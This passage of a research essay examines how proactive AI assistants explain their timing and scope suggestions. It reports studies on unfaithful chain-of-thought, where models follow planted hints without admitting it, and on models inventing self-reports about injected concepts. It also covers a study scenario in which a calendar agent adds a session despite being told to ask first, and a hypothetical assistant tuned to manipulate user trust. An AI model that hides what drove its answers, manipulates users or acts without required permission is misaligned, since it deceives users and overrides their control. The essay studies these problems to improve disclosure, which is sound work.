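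Much of this benefit may come from correcting bias. Someone who accepts or rejects nearly all advice makes avoidable mistakes even if her judgement is good, so reducing that bias raises her accuracy without changing d′. The gain in accuracy is still useful, but it doesn't show that people got better at telling right advice from wrong.

The method also requires a measure of how much the user trusts the AI. Participants rated their trust after every question, which few people would tolerate in a code editor. The best model for estimating trust from behaviour had a correlation of only 0.51 with participants' own ratings, and every model was poor at spotting very high or very low trust.

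Choosing which reasons to show a user according to her state of mind is also a nudge. A company could reverse the rule and have its assistant argue harder whenever her trust dipped and stay quiet whenever it was high, and she would still see only an ordinary explanation. Srinivasan and Thomason warn against using such a system to manipulate people, and encourage developers to tell users that it is modelling their trust. To judge the explanation, users would also need to know the rule used to select it.

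### Deciding before the advice appears

Another approach is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's, so they have something to compare it with. Physicians in the dermatology experiments deferred less when they made their own diagnosis first. This approach is one kind of cognitive forcing. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that cognitive forcing designs reduced reliance on wrong predictions. As Vasconcelos and colleagues point out, these designs also reduced reliance on correct predictions, and people performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

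People who commit to an answer before seeing an AI's advice often still switch to unhelpful advice. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 people answer logic questions from the American law school admission test before showing them advice from GPT-4o. When the advice contradicted someone's answer and following it would not help, people given no other safeguard switched to it 56% of the time. Since everyone answered first, the experiment doesn't show how much answering first helped.

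Bo and colleagues also tested three additions to the advice. One was a fixed disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". Another highlighted words where the model's uncertainty was high. The third left the answer unstated, so people had to work out from the argument which option it supported. The d′ and c values in the table are calculated from their published rates. They aren't comparable with values from other experiments, because they leave out every case where the person and the AI agreed from the start.

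| Added to the advice | Followed helpful advice | Followed unhelpful advice | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | 0.06 |

Highlighting mostly made people more wary, and they rejected more good advice as well as more bad advice. The implicit answer also made people more wary, but it may have helped them a little in telling good advice from bad. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the balance between useful and harmful reliance (p = 0.04), and Bo and colleagues didn't correct for the number of tests they ran.

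The disclaimer's advantage didn't carry over to a task where people estimated the number of beans in a jar. In that task, the AI's answer was left implicit by omitting the last step of its calculation. If any movement towards the AI's figure counts as following it, people followed helpful advice 67% of the time, down from 91%, presumably because many didn't want to do the sum. They also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they had spent on their own estimate.

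People were bad at noticing their mistakes. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after a wrong decision about whether to follow the advice than after a right one. A disclaimer may also wear off, since people learn to ignore a warning that never changes. If an assistant showed the same one under every suggestion, most of the benefit would probably disappear within a week or two, though the experiment was too short to test this.

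Having people answer parts of a question may work better than having them answer all of it. In one condition of *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people answered smaller sub-questions without seeing the model's answers. This approach did not produce the lopsided gains that came from showing people the model's top two answers.

### Explanations that people choose not to see

Even a well-designed explanation can't help someone who doesn't look at it. In Alex Chan's loan experiment, about 80% of participants chose to see the AI's risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*. When the explanation could reveal only arbitrary details instead of race and gender, people whose bonus depended on repayment were hardly more likely than others to skip it, so they weren't simply avoiding extra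 reading.

Chan's second experiment found a problem unrelated to guilt. An AI labelled a loan "high risk", possibly because the applicant had spent two years out of work. Participants said how much they would pay for an explanation that revealed whether the gap was the reason. They then learned, for free, that the applicant had spent those years studying full-time for a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because they now knew that the label was probably wrong if it was based on the gap.

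Instead, the amount people were willing to pay fell by about 26%. It rose, by about 24%, only when the researchers explained the logic to them. People seem to treat their own knowledge as a substitute for the explanation, without seeing that they need both.

This matters for trigger rules, which are useful mainly when combined with what the user already knows. If the programmer behaves like Chan's participants, knowing that the payment code has no tests will make her less interested in why the assistant suggested stopping. She then won't click "Why am I seeing this?" and won't learn that passing tests triggered the suggestion.

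### A reason for "let's stop here" that the user can judge

Nobody in these experiments was deciding when to stop work, but the designs that helped share several features that a procedural suggestion could have.

The explanations tended to look different when the advice was bad. The wrong route crossed a wall, and a muddled trace often came with a wrong answer. To help people judge a nudge like "let's stop here" in the same way, the explanation needs a specific observation about the current situation, such as "All the tests pass, but none of them cover the payment code."

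People also used evidence more when it was close at hand. The programmer should see the five open bugs beside the message, without following a link to a report. An argument against stopping should appear there too, as long as it is equally specific. "Stopping now leaves a bug that crashes the app" gives her something to weigh. "You may lose momentum" is less useful because it applies to any break.

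She also needs her own goal before the suggestion arrives. The assistant could ask at the start of the session how many bugs she plans to fix, and later show her answer next to its suggestion, "Let's fix only the first bug." She may still drop her plan, as many of Bo and colleagues' participants dropped their first answers, but she will know that she is changing it.

Chan's results suggest that the message should prompt the user to use what only they know, because they may not think of it themselves. A message like "This suggestion doesn't take your deadlines into account" is short enough to display every time and shows the user which fact to add.

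An assistant should save longer explanations for moments when a user is likely to agree without thinking, such as after she has accepted ten suggestions in a row. A brief pause and a counter-argument at that point would probably help her judge the advice better than the same paragraph under every message. The assistant should also tell her that the ten acceptances triggered the pause, so that she can turn off these pauses if she had good reasons for all ten.

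## Whether the stated reason is the real one

Telling the programmer that ten acceptances in a row triggered a pause helps her only if they did. An explanation is faithful if the stated reason matches what produced the behaviour. An unfaithful reason can still be sensible, and even true in general. For example, people do work better rested, even if that isn't why the message appeared on her screen.

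### Rules, models and companies

When an assistant displays "Let's stop here" with a reason, the reason can come from a written rule, the model, or the company that runs the assistant.

A written rule is a line of code or an instruction to the model, such as "Suggest stopping when all the tests pass." The assistant can quote it, and anyone with the logs can check whether the tests had passed each time it suggested stopping. The quotation can still mislead if someone changed the rule but not the message, if a bug stops the rule from running, or if another rule triggers most of the suggestions. The company's engineers could find this out fairly easily, but the programmer could catch it only if the message appeared when she knew a test had failed.

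When a user asks "Why did you suggest that?", the model generates a likely-sounding reason without any record of what happened, so the reason can be false. It may be the only explanation available when nobody can point to a rule, as with the unexplained reminders to rest that Claude has given some users. Checking whether it is true takes experiments on the model, which researchers and developers can run but users mostly can't.

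The company can also declare a purpose, such as protecting people's evenings, but that purpose can be false or only one of two. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, who found that disclosing a chatbot's intent halved its influence, warn that these disclosures depend on what the company reports, and want them to be binding and auditable. Logs alone wouldn't reveal the real purpose, because a two-hour limit on sessions protects evenings and saves computing costs equally well. To find out, someone would need the company's internal documents or an employee willing to talk.

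### Reasoning that leaves out the hint

Researchers have most often studied the model's own account of its reasons. In the usual test, they ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts two earlier studies. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that models often follow cues in a prompt without mentioning them. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

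Young ran the test on 12 newer or comparable reasoning models with 498 questions. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% between models and also varied by type of hint. Models acknowledged 79% of the hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, 54% of those presented as a Stanford professor's opinion, and 36% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer. An assistant in a code editor constantly encounters its user's opinions and its own earlier answers, but rarely a stolen answer key.

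These rates depend heavily on how researchers score the text. A second scoring method raised the overall rate to 82.6%. It gave 97% instead of 54% for the professor hint because it counted any mention of the professor, while the main method required the answer to depend on the hint. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's test and 39% in the 2025 one, partly because Young's hints were more explicit.

The user may not see the acknowledgement anyway. In a rougher keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress what they have recognised. A more mundane explanation is that final answers are short and nobody had asked what influenced them. Either way, the user can miss the acknowledgement, especially since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic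 appear to show users a summary of the reasoning instead of the original, as Palod and colleagues point out.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. It adds that mentioning the hint doesn't prove the hint influenced the answer, because a model may bring it up only when checking an answer it has already reached. This is fair, since every explanation leaves something out. For a procedural suggestion, though, the omitted part may be what the user most needs. If an AI suggests "let's stop here" because it was instructed to save computing costs, accurately saying that the tests pass doesn't make up for leaving out the instruction.

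### Explanations that predict behaviour

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, use a more forgiving standard. They count an explanation as faithful to the extent that it helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. Eighteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained their answers. Other models then predicted what each would answer about a patient who differed in one or two respects, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

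gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if accuracy rises from 70% to 76%, the gain is 0.06 ÷ 0.30, or 20%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. Models therefore seem to have some information about themselves that an outsider lacks.

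However, 5% to 15% of the explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men when swerving would have killed four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. With the sexes swapped, it swerved, though a reader of the first explanation would have expected it to drive straight on. The predictors were also language models, so the study doesn't show how much people would learn from the same explanations.

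### Asking a model about itself

Psychologists had similar doubts about people long before language models existed. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 argument that people often can't observe the processes behind their judgements and instead explain those judgements from general beliefs about how decisions work. Somebody can accurately report what she considered and still be wrong about why she decided.

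*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tests whether models can observe their own internal states. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, recorded the internal activity that goes with a concept, such as text in capital letters, added that pattern to a model while it was working, and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, both from 2025, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Lindsey calls the ability highly unreliable and warns that the model may invent any further details in its description.

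Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. At the most sensitive point, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of trials, but it named the right concept in at most 14%. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple". They conclude that the models can detect that something unusual has happened but make up what it was. The detection result also needs some caution, because at one setting Qwen with a concept injected also answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands.

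Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the models are detecting internal changes. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some topic. Models that had seemed to pass Lindsey's test often reported an injection in these trials too, and couldn't reliably distinguish the two kinds of trial when given a separate answer option for each. Singh and colleagues conclude that the evidence for introspection is insufficient, but they don't conclude that models lack the ability.

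Other results are more favourable. *Looking Inward* (2024) found evidence that models could learn to report facts about their own behaviour that weren't in their training data, though they struggled with longer tasks such as writing a story. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning how they tend to respond. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a model asked plainly about an injection almost never said yes, but better prompting greatly improved its reports. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an October overview, calls the evidence mixed.

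Even a model with good introspection couldn't always answer the programmer's question, because in many proactive assistants ordinary software decides when to call the model. If a counter outside the model triggers a message after 200 changed lines, the model has no internal trace of the counter. It can report the rule only if its instructions include it.

### The companion whose memory didn't work

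In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) compared what an assistant's makers and users believed about it with what its logs recorded. In September 2026 they published an audit of Lita, a companion they had built that started conversations with nine of their colleagues on Slack over about a month.

The researchers had told participants that Lita might contact them after about three minutes of silence. The software did generate a possible message roughly every three minutes, but a second call to the language model decided whether Lita could send it. The second call allowed a message for only three reasons: a clearly new topic, a reference to a specific past episode, or a first approach after at least ten minutes of silence. It also blocked messages that repeated a recent theme, came too soon after a conversation had closed, followed three unanswered messages, or arrived late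 at night without being urgent. The model was instructed to keep Lita silent if in doubt.

The three-minute notice was true, but only 441 of 56,289 candidate messages got through, so the timer had little to do with why any particular message appeared. A participant who wanted to understand the timing needed to know about the brake.

Knowing the brake's rules would not have been enough either. The rule against repeating a recent theme applied in 63% of all evaluations, yet two participants complained that Lita kept returning to the same topics. Ikeda and Ishikawa judged the brake both aggressive and inaccurate. A log can record which written rule a language model invoked, but someone has to read the messages to check whether the model applied it correctly.

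The audit also covered Lita's descriptions of itself. Participants rated its memory of past conversations fairly highly, at 67% of the scale, which was consistent with the logs. They rated its understanding of their interests at 50%. But the software meant to build a profile of each user had never worked. It compared new notes with old ones by splitting the text at spaces and looking for three shared words, but Japanese doesn't put spaces between words, so no note ever matched another. Lita discarded 74% of what it had written about its users, and kept only 12 of 61 notes about the person who talked to it most.

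Participants could ask to see Lita's current notes, but those didn't show what it had discarded. The developers, who had the code and the logs, didn't discover the fault until about four months after the deployment ended. Only one participant agreed that Lita was changing and growing through its conversations, so users didn't believe everything they were told about it. But the participants were a small group of colleagues who had little contact with Lita, and another model had drafted the self-description from Lita's notes.

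Ikeda and Ishikawa conclude that users can check claims when the evidence is in the assistant's behaviour or in themselves, but not when it is in the system's internal workings. Users can check some trigger rules but not others. The programmer can count the lines she has changed, but she may be unable to see how much of the company's computing budget is left.

### Whether people can tell

Users are poor at noticing when an AI's explanation doesn't match its actual reasoning, and many don't realise that it might not. In Kim and colleagues' first study, many participants thought ChatGPT's arguments for an answer at least partly described how it had reached that answer. Participants in Palod and colleagues' study preferred explanations that a different model wrote afterwards over the original model's reasoning traces.

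Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, had 99 people judge headlines that came with various explanations, some of which the model had deliberately falsified. People who rated the responses one at a time trusted the false explanations as much as the others. They ranked the false ones lower only when comparing responses side by side. An assistant normally shows one reason at a time, so its users would lack that comparison. The researchers assumed that the remaining explanations were accurate, which nobody had checked.

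Reading a model's full reasoning doesn't seem to help people much in telling whether a stated reason is the real one. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, showed 80 people a model's reasoning about simple sums and asked which of four earlier sentences had influenced a later one. The researchers had determined the answer by deleting each sentence in turn and letting the model continue. People were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In one example, the sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." The test is demanding, because deleting such a sentence may change only what the model writes next and not its final answer. But it does show that people can't tell from the text which sentences influenced later ones.

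### Adjusting to a rule that isn't running

A false reason can leave the programmer with less control than no reason at all. Suppose the assistant displays "Let's stop here" and adds that it suggests stopping when all the tests pass, but the real trigger is the usage allowance. She remembers that the payment code has no tests, so she spends an hour writing some, expecting the next suggestion to take them into account, but it doesn't. She turns off suggestions based on test results, but the messages keep coming. When the tests do happen to pass, she takes the message as a sign that the code is ready.

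If the message gave no reason, she would at least know that she didn't know why it had appeared. She might ignore it, ask a colleague or note when it came up. The false reason removes her motive to do any of this, and leads her to object to something that has no effect on when the message appears.

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested what happens when someone acts on a model's stated reason. Small open models chose between films or people, then named a fact they said was missing from the profile of an option they had rejected. About 32% of the specific complaints were wrong because the profile already included the fact. When the fact was missing, Rastogi added a sentence supplying it and asked again.

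Supplying the fact changed the model's choice significantly more often than adding an irrelevant sentence to the same profile, but only in one of three set-ups. The clearest result was that an irrelevant sentence had more effect on the option criticized in the model's stated reason than on one the model hadn't mentioned. A user who addressed the criticism could therefore see the model's choice change and conclude that the stated reason was real, when almost any edit to that option's profile might have had the same effect.

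Not every inaccurate reason does this kind of harm. If passing tests usually coincide with the real trigger, the explanation will help her predict the messages most of the time, which is roughly the standard that Mayne and colleagues use. Control also requires that changing the thing the explanation names changes the suggestion. A working rule about 200 changed lines meets this requirement, because the messages should come sooner if she lowers the number to 50.

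### What EU law requires

Different European laws, covering different products, require some disclosures about identity, purpose and trigger rules. Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system such as a chatbot. This duty covers the system's identity, but it doesn't require a chatbot to state what it is trying to get the user to do, or why it made a suggestion at a particular moment.

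Regulation 2024/900, on political advertising, goes further. As Rauchfleisch and Jungherr describe it, advertisers must label political advertisements and name their sponsors, which provides much of what a purpose disclosure would. If they use personal data to target or deliver an advertisement, they must also tell recipients the main parameters and the logic behind their selection. This is close to a trigger rule, since recipients learn why the message reached them. But the regulation doesn't govern AI chatbots.

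The Digital Services Act comes closest to requiring a general trigger rule. Article 27 requires online platforms that recommend content to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, including the most important criteria and why they matter more than others. Platforms must also describe any options users have for changing those parameters. In Bovens's terms, this discloses the type of influence but not each instance. Regulators can also require the largest platforms to explain how their recommenders work, so someone outside the company can check the published account.

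| Law | Identity | Purpose | Trigger rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50 | That the user is dealing with an AI | Not required | Not required |
| Regulation 2024/900 | Who sponsors the advertisement | That it is political advertising | Why it reached this person, if personal data played a part |
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Not required | Not required | The main parameters, in general terms |

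The programmer's assistant probably falls outside the last two laws because it doesn't carry political advertising or distribute content to the public. Its maker could comply with Article 50 by telling her that she is dealing with an AI, without explaining why "let's stop here" appeared.

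## Explaining suggestions about timing and scope

A company could tell the programmer more than the law requires, but its explanation of "Now is a good time to review this" would be true only if it matched how its software picks the moment. For that choice, several recent assistants still borrow from principles that a Microsoft researcher published in 1999.

### When an interruption is worth it

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft's email program that offered to put meetings in the user's calendar. Each time the user opened an email, a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something. LookOut could then offer help or leave her alone, and either choice could be a mistake.

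Horvitz gave each of these four outcomes a value for the user. Call B the benefit of wanted help, meaning how much better off she is if it arrives than if it doesn't. Call C the cost of an unwanted interruption, meaning how much worse off she is than if the software had stayed quiet. If p is the probability that she wants help, interrupting her is worthwhile on average when

p × B > (1 − p) × C

This is the same as requiring p to be above a threshold, p*:

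p* = C / (C + B)

Suppose an unwanted review message does the programmer 3 units of harm and a wanted one gives her 7 units of benefit. Then p* is 3 / (3 + 7) = 0.3, and the assistant should show the message whenever there is more than a 30% chance that she wants it.

Of the messages that only just clear this threshold, about seven in ten will be unwanted, even if the software works as intended. So she can't tell from a run of useless messages whether the assistant is misjudging her or its designers thought interruptions did little harm.

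The threshold also depends on whose costs and benefits go into it. An hour before a release, an interruption might cost her 28 instead of 3, which would raise p* to 0.8, but the assistant may have no information about the release. Her company might add 5 to the benefit because it wants more code reviewed. At the usual cost of 3, that would lower p* to 0.2, and she would start getting some messages that aren't worth the interruption to her. Horvitz used the user's own values, but the message wouldn't show her that somebody had added the company's.

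LookOut could also ask before doing anything. Asking does less harm than acting when the user doesn't want help, and slightly less good when she does. If asking has a harm of 1 and a benefit of 6, compared with 3 and 7 for acting, and p is the probability that she wants help, then asking is worth 6p − (1 − p) on average and acting is worth 7p − 3(1 − p). Asking is then better than staying quiet when p is above 1/7, and acting is better than asking only when p is above 2/3. The same calculation can therefore determine both when an assistant speaks and how much it does.

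### The signal, the confidence and the threshold

The signal behind a suggestion is the easiest part to disclose, because a message like "You have changed 240 lines since your last review" is short and the user can compare it with what she knows about those lines.

The assistant's confidence is less useful to her. "There is a 62% chance that you want to review this" is a guess about her own wishes, and she can usually tell whether it is right by asking herself. The figure might even sway her if she has no firm view. It becomes informative over many messages, because she could check whether she wanted to review about six in ten of those marked 60%.

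She would learn the most about the company from the threshold, since it reflects how much weight the company gives her attention. Few people would know how to interpret "p* = 0.3", but the company could write "This assistant will interrupt you even when the odds are two to one that you don't want it." Someone who reads that can reasonably decide to ignore most of the messages.

LookOut had a setting that let users judge its timing without being interrupted. In this setting, LookOut put a red check mark on a small icon whenever it would have acted, and users could hover over the icon to see what it would have done. A programmer could run her assistant this way for a week before letting it send messages.

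Many newer assistants have no numerical threshold to disclose. SpotMe, the dashboard assistant that Khan and colleagues built, sends the last 30 seconds of screen activity, speech and clicks to a language model every 15 seconds. It instructs the model to weigh the strength of the evidence, the expected benefit, and the drawbacks of staying silent and of intervening. These are roughly the factors Horvitz used, but described in words. SpotMe's log can therefore show the signals and a written account of the trade-off, but no number that users could compare across messages. Like any reason a model writes, the account may also not reflect how the model made its decision.

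All 16 people who used SpotMe rated its explanations at least 5 out of 7 for helping them understand why it had stepped in. But five of them couldn't see how it drew conclusions about them from the signals. One asked, "How would it know I'm confused?" and wondered whether it used the time between clicks or the movement of the cursor. A list of signals doesn't explain this inference, which is where a proactive assistant is most likely to go wrong.

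There can also be too many signals to list. In *ProAgent*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) contrast early assistants, which followed predefined rules, with their own, which infers what someone needs from the video, sound, motion and location data of smart glasses and a phone. "This appeared because you were near a bus stop" would fairly summarize the reasons for some of its suggestions, but a single sentence would leave out most of what mattered for others.

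### A second bug

An assistant also has to decide how much to do. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) describes proactive help along five dimensions. Two concern when the user will need the result and when the computer does the work. The other three concern scope: whether the help belongs to the current task, what triggers it (the user's request, an outside event or the agent's own review), and how far the agent goes. The agent can prepare material without showing it, suggest something, or act without asking.

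In one example from Oh and colleagues, a user asks an agent to fix a parsing error, and while doing so the agent also finds and fixes a separate defect in the same pipeline. They classify this as help within the task that the user's request triggered. They add that the agent might need to suggest the same correct fix instead of making it, depending on how involved the user wants to be.

The programmer might not agree that the second fix was part of the task, since she asked about only one error. A colleague may already be working on the other error, or she may have promised to change nothing else before the release. The agent could make the fix silently, make it and explain it, or explain it and offer to make it.

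| | What she learns | What happens if she does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Silent repair | Nothing, unless she reads through the changes | The second fix stays in |
| Explained repair | What changed and why | The second fix stays in |
| Explained offer | What would change and why | The second bug stays in |

The silent repair isn't a nudge, because it makes the choice for her. The explained repair and the explained offer could give the same reason, such as "This function also drops the last line of every file." But if she does nothing, the fix stays after the repair, while the bug stays after the offer. A good reason can persuade her that the repair was sensible, but it can't give her back the chance to decide beforehand.

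Oh and colleagues tested something close to this comparison. They asked 30 students and professionals to read scenarios that included four week-long logs and to imagine being the user. In one log, the user told a calendar agent always to get confirmation before adding a study session. The agent asked on the second day, but on the fourth it added a session and a reminder without asking, then reported exactly what it had added and that it had changed nothing else. The session was correct and didn't clash with anything.

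Full reporting didn't make up for the lack of permission. Across the logs, trust fell by 1.86 points on a five-point scale when the agent went from respecting the user's instruction to ignoring it, and rose by only 1.27 when the agent went back to respecting it. In the log where the agent ignored the instruction once and then complied, trust ended at 3.43, down from 4.43, although participants rated the final action as appropriate.

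Trust also fell when the agent kept asking after the user had told it to go ahead. In another part of the study, participants chose between an agent that followed the user's instruction but left something out and one that did perfect work but broke the instruction. They picked the first agent 68% of the time when the user had required approval, and 15% when the user had delegated the job.

This evidence is more about permission than explanation. The agent reported what it had done but didn't explain why it hadn't asked, and it didn't hide its action in any version. Someone who found an unexplained second fix in her own code might react more strongly than these readers did, or might just be glad the bug was gone.

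An assistant can also suggest doing less, as in "Let's fix only the first bug." One of Horvitz's principles was that software should do less, but do it correctly, when it is uncertain. For instance, when LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the likely week. The assistant may be limiting the scope for a similar reason. If it adds "Small changes are easier to review", the user may leave the other five bugs for another day. She learns more if it adds "The other five fixes failed their tests", because she then knows that the limit reflects what the assistant can do and that she may need to fix those bugs herself.

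Suggestions about what to look at next may need more explanation than suggestions about small fixes. Two of SpotMe's users worried about its offers to interpret the data or point them to another chart. One turned interpretation off. The other kept both but called them a "double-edged sword", because a suggestion to look at a particular state could set an agenda they wouldn't have chosen. Neither had the same concern about help resetting a filter.

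### Assistants that people could ignore

Several other research teams have recently let people work with assistants that speak first. A writing tool in which users write the rules for when the assistant speaks comes closest to telling users what prompts it to do so.

In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026) gave a writing tool to 16 employees of a large software company for a week. Each employee could create "partners" with a role, such as finding evidence, and choose which events would trigger them: a pause, the end of a sentence or a selected passage. The employees also wrote a "contextual heuristic" for each partner, describing in plain words when it should step in. For example, a "Corporate Speak Partner" was to appear when the writing was too casual.

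The participants made 54 partners and switched on all three events for more than half of them. Because a pause can mean that a writer is stuck or that she is thinking, they relied mainly on the written condition to pick out the right moments. The software showed 1,100 small tags beside the text, each with a partner's name, and people opened 42% of them. They opened 65% of the tags that followed a selected passage but only 36% of those that followed a pause.

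By Horvitz's rule, even the pause tags could have been worth showing. If writers wanted every tag they opened, and the harm and benefit were 3 and 7, each tag would have been worth about 0.6 on average. But people may open a tag out of curiosity and find nothing useful, so 0.6 is probably too high.

When a writer opened a suggestion, it first described what they seemed to be doing, such as moving from general principles to examples. This description is part of a trigger explanation. One participant used it to check whether the partner had understood. Another said it made them confident that what came next would be relevant. A reason can make people less careful by giving them this kind of confidence. The study can't show which reaction was more common. It also can't show whether the descriptions made the suggestions more persuasive, because every participant saw the descriptions.

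*AToM CoWriter* (Yoshida, Tateno and colleagues, 2026) tested a story-writing assistant with a much cruder trigger, which generated suggestions after 20 seconds without typing. Eleven people wrote one story with it and another with an ordinary chatbot that they had to prompt. They rated the proactive version better for expressing themselves, and the researchers found no significant loss of control or ownership. Some still complained about the timing, including one who said that "the thought process itself has value".

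Yoshida and colleagues think people may have kept their sense of ownership because the suggestions were easy to reject. Someone who has written a careful prompt may feel committed to the result, but can easily discard a suggestion they never asked for. The study didn't test this explanation, and with only 11 participants it could easily have missed a moderate loss of control. Rejecting suggestions also wasn't effortless for everyone, since some participants felt rushed by the small red dot that announced a new one.

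Their second experiment, with ten people, is more worrying for disclosure because most participants noticed no difference between two versions of the software that chose suggestions differently. The timing stayed the same, but one version also used typing and editing patterns to choose what to suggest. People opened 20.5% of the suggestions that appeared within their text in that version, compared with 7.4% in the other, though the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. If a company changed the rule behind its suggestions, users probably wouldn't find out by paying attention.

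*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai et al., 2026) studied the minutes people spend waiting for an AI agent to finish a job. A side panel called Sidecar suggested ideas to explore during the wait and listed decisions the agent had made without being told to. Each of the 16 participants did one task with the panel and one without it.

With the panel, people spent 13% of their waiting time away from the agent's browser tab, compared with 35% without it, and their attention felt less fragmented. But they found the work more demanding with the panel (a median rating of 5 out of 7) than without it (2.5). They opened 45 of the 112 suggestions and explicitly dismissed only five, because ignoring a suggestion took no effort.

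The list of decisions is a form of scope disclosure, and it worked partly because it came early. Six participants found choices they didn't want while the agent was still working. One of them realised they wanted a different game from the one the agent was building, and could step in before it was finished. But a designer with no coding background had no use for a note about the algorithm and would have liked to know where the font came from. Which decisions are worth disclosing depends on which ones the user meant to hand over.

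An assistant can also adapt to a user's preferences without stating them as rules. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (Xuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists rules that people might want, such as "Always ask before purchases over $50", but its assistant learns such preferences from simple feedback by adjusting the model's internal activity. In a study with 34 people, satisfaction, trust and comfort rose as the assistant adapted. Users of such a system may get better-timed messages without having any rules they can read.

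### None of these studies varied the reason alone

None of these studies kept the suggestion and its timing the same while changing only the explanation, so they can't isolate the effect of giving a reason.

| Study | People | What differed | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | 30 | Whether the agent followed the user's instruction about asking first | Trust, choice of agent |
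| Khan and colleagues | 16 | Nothing, as everyone went through the same stages | Ratings, chosen settings |
| Zhang and colleagues | 16 | Nothing, as everyone used the same tool | Suggestions opened, ratings |
| Pu and colleagues | 16 | Whether the side panel was there | Time away, attention, mental demand |
| Yoshida and colleagues, first experiment | 11 | Proactive help or a chatbot | Creativity, workload, control |
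| Yoshida and colleagues, second experiment | 10 | What the software used to choose suggestions | Suggestions opened |
| Xuan and colleagues | 34 | Whether the assistant had adapted to the person | Preferred responses, satisfaction, trust |

Some of Khan and colleagues' participants understood the reason for a decision and still rejected the decision. A stated reason therefore doesn't automatically persuade people, at least when they have a log open and a researcher is asking what they think of it.

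Circumstances can also greatly change acceptance when the stated reason stays the same. Participants in Oh and colleagues' study would accept correct help that competed with their current work 27% of the time, but would accept help that the agent prepared overnight 98% of the time, even if it needed correcting in the morning. With effects this large, an experiment in which the explained message also arrived at a better moment would mostly measure the effect of timing, not of the explanation.

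Showing users the rule that triggered a suggestion may help them reject badly timed suggestions and keep the good ones, but this is still an inference from experiments on other kinds of advice. The inference seems fairly safe when the user can observe the signal behind the suggestion and has relevant information that the software lacks. It is much weaker when the explanation is an inferred state, such as "You seem stuck", which a tired user may accept without checking.

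### A benefit, a rule and a rule she can change

The review message could include the claim that people catch more mistakes while code is fresh, the 200-line rule that triggers the message, or that rule plus buttons to change or mute it.

A new programmer might learn something from the benefit claim the first time she reads it, but like the line about working better rested, it stays the same whether or not the suggestion is well timed. An experienced programmer can see from the trigger rule that the message doesn't apply after a big rename. The rule helps a beginner much less, because she may not know whether 200 lines is a lot. The assistant could show her the rule first and keep the benefit claim one click away.

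If the programmer can edit the rule, she can improve the signal by telling the assistant to ignore renames. She can also block messages before noon, which gives the software information about C that it could hardly have inferred. Both changes add knowledge that the designers didn't have when they chose 200 lines.

People seem able to write such rules. Zhang and colleagues' participants did so by imagining the finished text or recalling where they usually got stuck. But they used 35 of their 54 partners in only one session, so many rules were probably tied to a single piece of writing. SpotMe's users also wanted different things at different times. At the end, seven chose direct help, four wanted it to ask first, two wanted it silent, and three said it would depend. One preferred direct help with unfamiliar topics but wanted to be asked first when they felt confident. A button that mutes messages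 for the afternoon may therefore be more useful than a permanent setting.

A user who mutes suggestions never learns which good ones she missed. SpotMe helps by logging the occasions when it stayed silent. One participant switched from direct help to being asked first partly because they could later look up what the assistant had considered.

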